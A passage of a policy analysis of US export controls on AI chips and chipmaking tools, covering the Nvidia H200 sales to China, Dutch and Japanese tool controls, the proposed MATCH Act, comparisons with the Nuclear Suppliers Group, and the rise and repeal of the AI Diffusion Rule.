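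The summit was probably not the only reason for that decision, because Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for it for months. The link to rare earths is clearer for the design software and the H20, because the exchange took place within weeks and American officials acknowledged it.

China has kept much of its leverage during the truce. It still requires licenses to export the original seven rare earths. It has suspended a 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that sales to American military users remain prohibited.

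The pauses now run for two months at a time. On 9 November 2026, a day before the October controls were due to return, China's commerce ministry extended their suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The wider trade truce also expires on 10 January. The ban on gallium and the other metals is suspended until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

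Chips remain the hardest part of the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced new controls on chips and rented computing power in other countries, and Beijing protested. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders as friendly but the chip disputes as unresolved. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. China extended the suspension of its metals ban after the new American rule came out, so it had not retaliated by reinstating the ban. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the two sides might negotiate right up to the January deadline.

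### Whether the sales help the United States

One of the administration's two grounds for defending the H200 sales is economic. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying they would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from the sales in one quarter. If customs officers valued the chips at their selling price, the tariff on them would have brought the Treasury about $600 million.

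The other argument for controlled sales is that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that such sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to another company's chips is slow and expensive. Every H200 sold in China would then be a lost sale for Huawei, and the United States could threaten to cut off supplies later. Chinese customers' willingness to pay triple the old price suggests that they find Nvidia hard to replace.

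Beijing also influences this choice. Tang and Tran cite reports that it sometimes made companies buy a minimum share of domestic chips before it would approve foreign ones, a ratio known as "70:30". They conclude that the H200 policy is not changing China's plan to build its own AI industry, and that the imports may temporarily meet demand while domestic production grows. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published the day BIS released the rule, noted that even David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

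Critics worry most about the computing power the sales add. Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimated that the January rule would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips the researchers expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. DeepSeek's work with the H800 is evidence that Chinese developers can make good use of the chips they are allowed to buy.

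So far, Beijing's rationing has kept the numbers well below that estimate. Some of the licensed chips may also have replaced computing power that Chinese companies would otherwise have rented abroad. Still, if Chinese factories make fewer than 500,000 comparable chips this year, the 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly willing to admit would increase the new supply by more than 40 percent. They would also be used to train AI models, where Chinese chips have the most trouble competing.

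A large volume of sales might create the dependence that supporters want, but it would also add a lot of the computing power that critics fear, and a small volume does little of either. Beijing decides the volume, and it has tried to allow H200s in where it needs them most while reserving inference for Chinese suppliers. On the evidence so far, the critics are right that the sales have not given the United States much lasting influence. The harm they feared has also been smaller than the American rules alone would have allowed.

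### Compared with the nuclear suppliers' rules

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) seldom changes its main conditions. Its 20 percent ceiling on enrichment dates from 1978 and its requirement for full-scope safeguards from 1992. BIS changed China's access to AI chips at least four times between October 2023 and January 2026, sometimes tightening the limits and sometimes loosening them. It did not need other governments to agree, because Nvidia and AMD are American companies and the foreign direct product rule covers the factories that make their chips. Nor could other governments make the United States keep its earlier rules.

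Some of this change is reasonable. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 is enough for a bomb however centrifuge technology changes, but a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which described the best chip on sale in early 2022, is less than a seventh of a B200's. Kessler has argued that controls should change with technology.

Whether BIS should raise the limit depends on the limit's purpose. If BIS wants to keep China a certain distance behind the United States, it should raise the limit as American chips improve. If it wants to deny China the computing power for particular military uses, the release of newer American chips is no reason to raise the limit, because an H200 is just as useful for designing a weapon after the B200 comes out. American officials have given both reasons, and Tang and Tran find that the officials still haven't decided which result they want. The NSG has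 an easier job because its members at least agree that they are trying to prevent new nuclear arsenals.

The H200 decision resembles the NSG's 2008 exemption for India. In both cases, the United States relaxed a rule it had championed, partly for the sake of a wider relationship with the buyer and partly for American sales. But every NSG member had to consent to the India exemption, while BIS issued the January chip rule alone. A later administration could withdraw the rule just as easily, though it could not recover chips already delivered.

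The United States also collects a quarter of the value of each H200 shipment, whereas the India exemption gave no government a percentage of the sales. That revenue gives the United States a reason to keep approving shipments, and may lead other governments to doubt that it refuses other exports for security reasons.

India made concessions related to the technology it was buying, such as opening more reactors to inspection. China instead offered rare earths, soybean purchases and action against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. It made no promise about military use of the chips, so the restriction on such use depends on what Nvidia and its customers tell BIS.

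## Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

The United States can decide by itself whether to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. It has less control over the machines that make chips, because Dutch and Japanese companies sell several of the most important ones. Since 2019, it has persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict some of these exports. Congress is now considering the MATCH Act, which would extend American rules to Dutch and Japanese machines if the two governments don't adopt similar rules.

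### Who makes the machines

No American company makes advanced lithography machines. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, which print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). It is also the main seller of immersion DUV machines, which use 193 nm light and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. Nikon of Japan also sells immersion machines, while Canon sells older types. A chipmaker without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing a layer several times with an immersion machine. This takes longer and spoils more chips, but China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, used this method to make a 7 nm processor for Huawei in 2023.

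American companies are stronger in the other steps. Applied Materials and Lam Research make deposition and etching tools, and KLA makes machines that inspect wafers for defects. But Japan's largest toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, also sells deposition and etching tools, and it dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals before lithography. If American companies alone stopped selling to a Chinese plant, it would struggle to replace KLA's machines but could buy many of its other tools from Tokyo Electron.

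American officials knew when they wrote the October 2022 rules that they needed other countries to join. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a CSIS paper by Allen and Goldston, cites one official who told Reuters that the controls would otherwise lose their effect over time. The United States had some leverage, because the light source in ASML's EUV machines comes from San Diego and most advanced tools contain some American technology.

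### How the controls developed, 2019–2024

The Dutch government stopped licensing EUV exports to China in 2019, after pressure from American officials. It didn't need a new law, because EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export-control group that replaced CoCom. *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

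Immersion DUV machines were not on the Wassenaar list. It covered lithography machines with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or with a smallest printable feature of 45 nm or less by this formula:

smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. For ASML's immersion machines it is 1.35, so the formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm. That put the machines just outside the limit, although chipmakers can print much finer patterns than this with repeated exposures.

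The American rule of October 2022 went much further than the Dutch refusal. It controlled some deposition tools and required a licence for any item under US rules bound for a Chinese plant that made advanced chips. The thresholds were 16 nm or smaller for processors, 18 nm or smaller for DRAM (a computer's working memory) and 128 layers or more for NAND (storage memory). The rule also barred American citizens and companies from supporting such plants without a licence, even if all the equipment was foreign. American engineers left some Chinese plants within days, but Dutch engineers could still service Dutch machines there.

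In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington on chipmaking tools. None of the three governments published a text, so the main public evidence of what they agreed is the new controls that the Netherlands and Japan announced in March. Japan's took effect on 23 July and the Dutch ones on 1 September.

Chinese companies bought more chipmaking tools in the months in between. A *Financial Times* analysis, cited by Allen and Goldston, found that China imported $5 billion worth in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the tools came from the Netherlands and Japan. The timing suggests that many Chinese chipmakers wanted to get their machines before the rules changed, although they were expanding anyway.

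| In force | Government | What it covers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines | All DUV machines |
| October 2022 | United States | Some deposition tools; American goods and staff at advanced Chinese plants | Most foreign tools and foreign engineers |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of tool for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection | Servicing by Japanese engineers; bans on particular Chinese companies |
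| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines; some deposition tools | Two older immersion models; dry DUV machines |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Adds the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Dry DUV machines; servicing by Dutch engineers |
| December 2024 | United States | Foreign tools that contain any American-origin chip | Tools shipped from exempt countries, including the Netherlands and Japan |

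Dry DUV machines, which have no water under the lens, print coarser patterns and mostly make older kinds of chip. The two older immersion models were a harder case because a chipmaker could use them for some of the same work as the newer ones. When the Dutch left them out in 2023, the United States claimed control that October over those that contained any American parts and were bound for an advanced Chinese plant. The Dutch rule of September 2024 moved the decision on these exports from the US government to a Dutch minister, but it probably changed ASML's sales very little.

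In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking tools containing any American-origin chip. It counted a chip as American if it was made using American equipment, a definition that Allen and Goldston say covers effectively every chip in the world. BIS then exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea got no exemption, but could get one by adopting equivalent controls.

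The exemption rewarded the Dutch and Japanese governments for the controls they already had and left their companies freer than American ones. If BIS has put a Chinese plant on its list of restricted buyers, Lam Research can't sell it an etching tool without an American licence, which BIS will probably refuse. Tokyo Electron can ship a similar tool from Japan if Japanese rules allow it.

### Gaps in Dutch and Japanese law

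The Dutch and Japanese governments can require a licence to export a type of machine, but they have much less power over who buys it, what the buyer makes with it, and whether an engineer goes to repair it.

The American list of restricted buyers, the Entity List, includes Huawei and several Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers. The European Union and its member states have no equivalent under export-control law. To restrict a particular company they have to use sanctions, which all 27 EU governments must approve. Japan has a list, but it covers only organisations connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

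Dutch and Japanese controls based on what the buyer will make are similarly limited. They mainly concern weapons of mass destruction and military uses, so they don't cover an unlisted tool just because it is going to an advanced chip plant. In 2022, the United States extended its own rules to such plants by deciding that help with advanced chips could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston found that none of the allies they studied interprets its law this way. As a result, the Netherlands and Japan don't stop their citizens from supporting advanced plants in China.

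Neither country has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so a company may be able to avoid a control by making the product somewhere else. In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride and some other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis, cited by Allen and Goldston, found that Japanese companies then moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal, but it defeated much of the purpose of the control.

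Licensing policy also differs. BIS generally presumes that it will deny licenses to sell advanced chipmaking tools to China, while according to 2023 reports, Japanese officials were starting without that presumption. The two governments can therefore control the same machine but make different decisions about selling it to a Chinese buyer.

Dutch and Japanese law appears to allow controls on items that Wassenaar doesn't cover. In 2023, the Netherlands imposed such controls under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan did so under a trade law from 1949. This is hard to reconcile with Benson and Linafelter's claim, in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, that the two countries cannot control such items. Their claim that broader controls would need slow and difficult work by legislators is more convincing,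 but the main obstacle to extra list-based controls has been a lack of political will.

### Wassenaar and Pax Silica

The Wassenaar Arrangement was the obvious place to agree on common controls. Its 42 members include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States, and it already maintains a list of dual-use goods. But every member, including Russia, must agree to add an item. Members can usually do so only once a year, and a new entry can take up to three years even in good conditions.

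Russia's membership is one of several problems with using the Wassenaar Arrangement for chip controls. Its founding document says that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states, whereas the chip controls are aimed mainly at China. Members also make their own licensing decisions, so even if Russia had agreed to list immersion DUV machines, the Netherlands could have continued to approve every sale of them to China.

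Some like-minded governments now coordinate without Russia in an informal arrangement that Allen and Goldston call "Wassenaar minus one". They agree on new entries together, and each adds them to its own national list. This is faster, but no treaty or founding document requires them to keep their controls the same.

The United States and several partners signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 to make AI supply chains more secure, from minerals to data centres. Japan signed at the launch, while the Netherlands attended without signing. The signatories promised to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology, but the declaration has no control list or licensing policy and doesn't oblige anyone to refuse an export. It may help governments work together on controls later.

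### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

The Senate version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list the tools and plants it covers. A tool would qualify if China and other "countries of concern" did not make enough comparable ones to meet 75 percent of their own demand. A Chinese tool would count as comparable only if chipmakers elsewhere were just as willing to buy it as the market leader's. All immersion DUV machines would be on the list from the start, along with some etching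 and deposition tools.

American officials would meanwhile ask each supplier country to adopt two sets of controls. Under the first, the country would refuse licences for the listed tools throughout China, except for existing foreign-owned plants. Under the second, it would cut off almost all supplies and servicing to certain Chinese plants, including those that make advanced chips and any owned by Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker. The bill's definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

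After 150 days, the two departments would have to tell Congress either that a supplier country had adopted the controls or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's tools. The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country was taking concrete steps to comply. The Commerce Department could lift its controls after the country adopted equivalent ones.

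American jurisdiction would cover any foreign tool that had any American content or contained chips presumably made with the help of American technology or equipment. ASML could not avoid American jurisdiction by replacing its American suppliers, because its machines would still need chips.

The 150-day deadline is tight. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took about 177 days to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands took about 217. Both would have missed the deadline, although the full extension would have given them enough time. Those controls were also simpler, because they only added machines to a list. To meet the second set of demands, the Dutch government would need to block supplies and servicing to particular companies, but its export-control law doesn't let it do that. It could use other policies with the same practical effect, but the bill lets American officials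 decide whether those are good enough.

### The case for the bill

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that China can still get much of what it needs from allied countries. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington campaign group, calls this the "allied gap". Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that without these tools China could not make its own chips, and probably would not be able to for years, as quoted in People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The sponsors also want American toolmakers to compete on equal terms. If Lam Research loses an order because of American rules and Tokyo Electron wins it, the United States loses the revenue and China still gets the tool.

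The gap in the controls is widest in servicing. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take time to affect them. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese plants would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. By restricting servicing, the MATCH Act would limit China's use of machines it already owns, which no Dutch or Japanese control has yet done to the same extent.

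A sudden loss of maintenance would also do harm outside China. CXMT and YMTC make ordinary memory chips as well as advanced ones, and demand from AI data centres has already made memory scarce. Benson and Linafelter report that memory prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and warn that disrupting the two companies could raise prices further for American cloud companies and electronics makers.

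They also doubt that BIS could do the diplomacy. It has lost many experienced staff, including people who negotiated earlier agreements, and has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings. The bill states that a diplomatic agreement, encouraged by positive incentives, is the best route to common controls. It directs officials to assess such incentives but provides no money for them.

### The Dutch objections

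The Dutch government's main objection is that the decision belongs to the Netherlands. On 18 November, Stanciuc quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the US bill went much too far and could stop ASML from doing business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The government prefers to judge each sale separately and to agree on controls voluntarily.

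Restrictions on business with China could cost ASML a lot of revenue. IO+ puts China's share of the company's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025 at 33 percent, while Benson and Linafelter put it at 27 percent. The difference may depend on whether the figure includes servicing. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. He has also argued that restricting sales would lead Chinese companies to build their own tools sooner.

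Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own interest because ASML buys optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that existing European controls were effective and had no leakage. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the bill's sponsors, who mostly object to sales and servicing that European rules allow.

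A better European argument is that the United States is asking others to give up more than it gives up itself. A Dutch minister would have to explain to voters why ASML should stop repairing old machines in China while Nvidia has licences to sell H200s there. The sponsors can reply that tools matter more than chips, because a Chinese plant with good tools can keep making chips for years. But Washington would be more likely to persuade the Dutch of this if its own policy were stricter.

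The Netherlands also has to consider Chinese retaliation. In autumn 2025, it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting chip shortage halted production at Honda plants in Mexico. In April 2026, China issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML could face American penalties for servicing a Chinese customer and Chinese penalties for refusing.

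### The defence bill

Supporters have tried to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament this had made the act much more likely to be adopted, and that his first priority was to get it removed from the defence bill.

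Lobbying intensified in early December. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the Dutch parliament sent American lawmakers a letter arguing that they risked undermining the technological advantage they wanted to protect, as reported in The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten then announced his own appeal to Congress.

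On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export-control bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main one as a ban of at least 18 months on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Two days later, the Taiwanese report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) said that Congress was trying to include the MATCH Act and expected a final vote before the holiday recess. The bill was not yet law, and its final wording may differ from the April version.

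The White House has kept some distance from the bill. A senior European official quoted by 葉 said the White House had described it as Congress's own initiative. The administration has reason to be cautious, because a law requiring new controls on a fixed schedule would leave it less to offer China in talks on extending the trade truce.

### A small group compared with the Nuclear Suppliers Group

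On paper, the chip-tool arrangement looks much weaker than the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which has 48 members and published guidelines. The arrangement consists mainly of three governments, has no published text and targets China, which belongs to the NSG.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began with only seven governments, which could supply most of what a nuclear weapons programme would need. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan are in a similar position with chipmaking tools. If Portugal or New Zealand joined them, Chinese companies would lose almost no suppliers, but the group would have another government to consult. Dutch consent has been enough to keep EUV machines out of China. The NSG has grown well beyond its original seven members, but it did not stop China from building reactors in Pakistan.

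Secrecy has probably helped as well. The Dutch and Japanese rules don't mention China, and the two governments have often acted discreetly to reduce the risk of retaliation. They might not have signed a public document that named China.

The arrangement is much weaker on the terms of sale. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have not announced a duty like the NSG's to consult a member that has already refused a sale, though they may consult privately. If the United States refuses to let Applied Materials sell a deposition tool to a Chinese plant, Japan can approve a similar sale by Tokyo Electron without breaking any public commitment. The three governments still disagree about servicing and which Chinese companies to cut off.

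A small group also depends heavily on each member. If the Dutch government started approving EUV sales to China, Japan could not make up for it, and the United States could only try to block the sales through its control over the machines' American parts. The economic burden is also uneven. ASML bears most of the Dutch share, and China can retaliate against the Netherlands by withholding goods that Dutch industry needs, a kind of leverage that Pakistan and North Korea never had over nuclear suppliers.

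When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), it accepted the group's control lists, which matters because it is a major supplier, but it also gained the power to block the group's decisions. China is outside the group of countries that control chipmaking tools, so it can't veto those controls, but it has no obligation to respect them and a strong incentive to evade them.

A small group is easier to run, and for EUV machines it has probably worked better than a large one would have. Adding members would not help much with immersion DUV machines and servicing, because what is missing there is common licensing terms and a duty to consult about refusals. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could agree on both by themselves.

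The MATCH Act could produce common terms faster, but it would do so by overriding a government whose cooperation the controls depend on. In the 1970s, the United States also pressed reluctant nuclear suppliers hard, but it compensated France for a lost sale. Negotiation can be slow. The nuclear suppliers took fourteen years after their first guidelines to require full-scope safeguards, and chip technology changes too quickly for controls that late to be much use. Even so, the Dutch accepted controls on EUV in 2019 and on more DUV machines in 2023 and 2024 without a law like the MATCH Act, so further negotiation is more promising than the bill's deadline implies.

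## The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

Limits on selling chips to China achieve little if Chinese companies can buy the same chips through another country. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favoured buyers. The rule was the closest the United States has come to a worldwide licensing system for chips. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS removed most of it from the regulations in November 2026.

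### Three tiers of countries

The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered the chips that faced the strictest limits for China: those with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some slower but densely built ones. A buyer's terms depended on which of three groups of countries, usually called tiers, it belonged to.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to anyone outside the tier, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced AI models.

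The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS left the existing near-ban on sales to them unchanged. The middle tier was every other country, including Poland, Israel, Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates. As in its earlier rules, BIS considered where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located.

Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Elon Musk's xAI had put twice that many into a single data centre in 2024. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. A government could double its cap by giving Washington certain assurances, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Because BIS set the cap in TPP, a country buying faster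 chips would have reached it with fewer of them, about 22,000 in the case of Nvidia's B200.

Two kinds of purchase did not count against the cap: small orders, which needed no licence, and chips for data-centre operators that BIS had checked and approved.

| Limit for the middle tier | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
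| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The country cap alone understates how much computing power a middle-tier country could have had. With three approved national operators, such a country could have had the equivalent of 960,000 H100s by 2027, in addition to the 50,000 allowed under the cap.

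### Terms for trusted operators

An operator had to apply for approval and meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chains. It also had to disclose any dealings with the governments or armed forces of bottom-tier countries. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval.

Companies headquartered in the top tier could apply for a universal authorisation, which let them build data centres in the top and middle tiers without a fixed cap. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s, for example, could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates.

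Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) found no precedent in American export rules for telling companies where to keep their computing power. The 50 percent requirement looks partly like industrial policy, because a data centre in Japan or Britain would have carried little more risk of diversion than one in Texas.

### The control on model weights

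The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers set during an AI model's training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training. The control applied to models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and whose developers kept the weights private. Perkins Coie estimated that this threshold was about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, so existing models were unaffected.

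BIS would normally refuse to license such weights for companies based outside the top tier. Top-tier companies could store their own weights in a middle-tier country if the site met the security standards. BIS put no new restriction on customers using the models over the internet.

Under the control, the United States also claimed authority over foreign models trained on chips subject to its rules. The law firm Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would know about this claim or accept it.

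The rule exempted published model weights and closed models no more capable than the best published one. The second exemption was reasonable, because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download an equally good one. But it meant that the rule could protect only the lead that closed models had over published ones, and that a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by publishing a model stronger than any already published.

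### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

The Diffusion Rule was meant to control where anyone could build clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, whereas earlier chip rules were meant to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from the Chinese military. BIS argued that such models could help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. It also cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where no licence was needed. A worldwide licence requirement would show BIS where the chips were going.

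BIS set the limits for national operators so that their clusters would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed for the most advanced models. It did not want to stop other countries from developing AI. A country that used its whole cap of 50,000 H100s to train one model could have reached the weight-control threshold of 10^26 operations in about two months, if the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. By then, American companies would probably have been training much larger models.

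The caps were also an incentive. A government that wanted more chips could offer assurances, and a company could improve its security to become an approved operator. Gibson Dunn expected this to draw middle-tier countries towards American technology and American policy on China.

### The objections

Nvidia criticized the rule on the day it came out. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret, that the rule would cover technology already found in gaming PCs, and that it would waste America's technological lead. The point about gaming PCs was weak, because the rule let sellers ship chips not designed for data centres to any country outside the bottom tier. Nvidia's argument about competition was stronger, since a customer who can't get enough American chips has a reason to look for alternatives. But Chinese chipmakers could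 not meet demand even at home in 2025, so few customers could have switched quickly.

Excluded allies had a stronger complaint. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although all 27 apply the same dual-use regulation and belong to a single market. European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Gibson Dunn thought that Washington believed the middle-tier countries all lacked adequate controls on advanced chips and computing power. That may explain why Singapore was in the middle tier, but it is harder to see how it explains placing Ireland in the top tier and Poland in the middle.

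The Trump administration called the rule's paperwork requirements "burdensome", according to a May 2025 report by Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. The administration also said that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Any worldwide system would have required some paperwork, and BIS would have needed many more staff to check data centres on several continents. The administration could have kept the system and moved more allies into the top tier, but it chose to abandon the tiers.

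### Non-enforcement in 2025, removal in 2026

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later. The announcement did not legally rescind the rule, though many accounts, including the Congressional Research Service's, describe it as rescinded from that point. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still in force a year later because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it.

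Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the press release fell under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast procedure for cancelling them. Commerce replied that the release only announced the start of a process. GAO agreed about the planned repeal, but found that the Act covered the decision to stop enforcement because it had already relieved every exporter of obligations. Commerce should therefore have sent the release to Congress first. The finding had little practical effect because the non-enforcement policy continued.

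Leaving the rule in the regulations without enforcing it also confused exporters. BIS had put the new worldwide license requirement in the same paragraph of the regulations as the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, so some exporters asked whether non-enforcement had suspended both. BIS answered that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

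BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November, in the same rule that created new licensing requirements for rented computing power and for chip sales to several more countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

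Two parts of the rule survived its withdrawal. Private companies can still receive controlled chips without a licence in order to develop, make or store such chips, an exception that keeps factories and packaging plants supplied. The foreign direct product rule also still applies to advanced chips worldwide, even if their destination needs no licence, so BIS already has jurisdiction over the chips if it later wants to require a licence for another country.

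### Deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

After May 2025, a buyer in Malaysia could again get advanced chips without a licence, provided it had no Chinese parent company. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed a licence, which BIS had required for both countries since 2023. The Trump administration negotiated with each government separately.

President Trump arrived in Riyadh on the day of the Commerce Department's announcement. Nvidia said it would sell Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, 18,000 of its GB300 chips, and several hundred thousand chips over five years. Two days later in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president presented plans for a group of data centres that would use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company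 G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

Licences took longer. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain. It said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish. The White House had said in May that the Emirates would align its security rules, including protections against diversion, with American ones, and would finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those it built at home.

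These first licences exceeded the Diffusion Rule's country cap but not what the rule as a whole would have allowed. A GB300 is at least as fast as a B200, so 35,000 of them have a combined TPP of at least 1,260 million, compared with the cap of 790 million. An approved national operator could have had more than 1,260 million by the end of 2025. But under the reported Emirati plan, G42 would have received 100,000 chips a year and passed the rule's 2027 limit for a national operator within two years.

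The bilateral approach let officials negotiate conditions for a particular buyer, and the Emirates offered investment that no general rule would have required. But other governments can't tell which security terms would earn them the same access, and outsiders can't judge whether the terms are strict enough. The Diffusion Rule's standards were public and the same for every middle-tier applicant.

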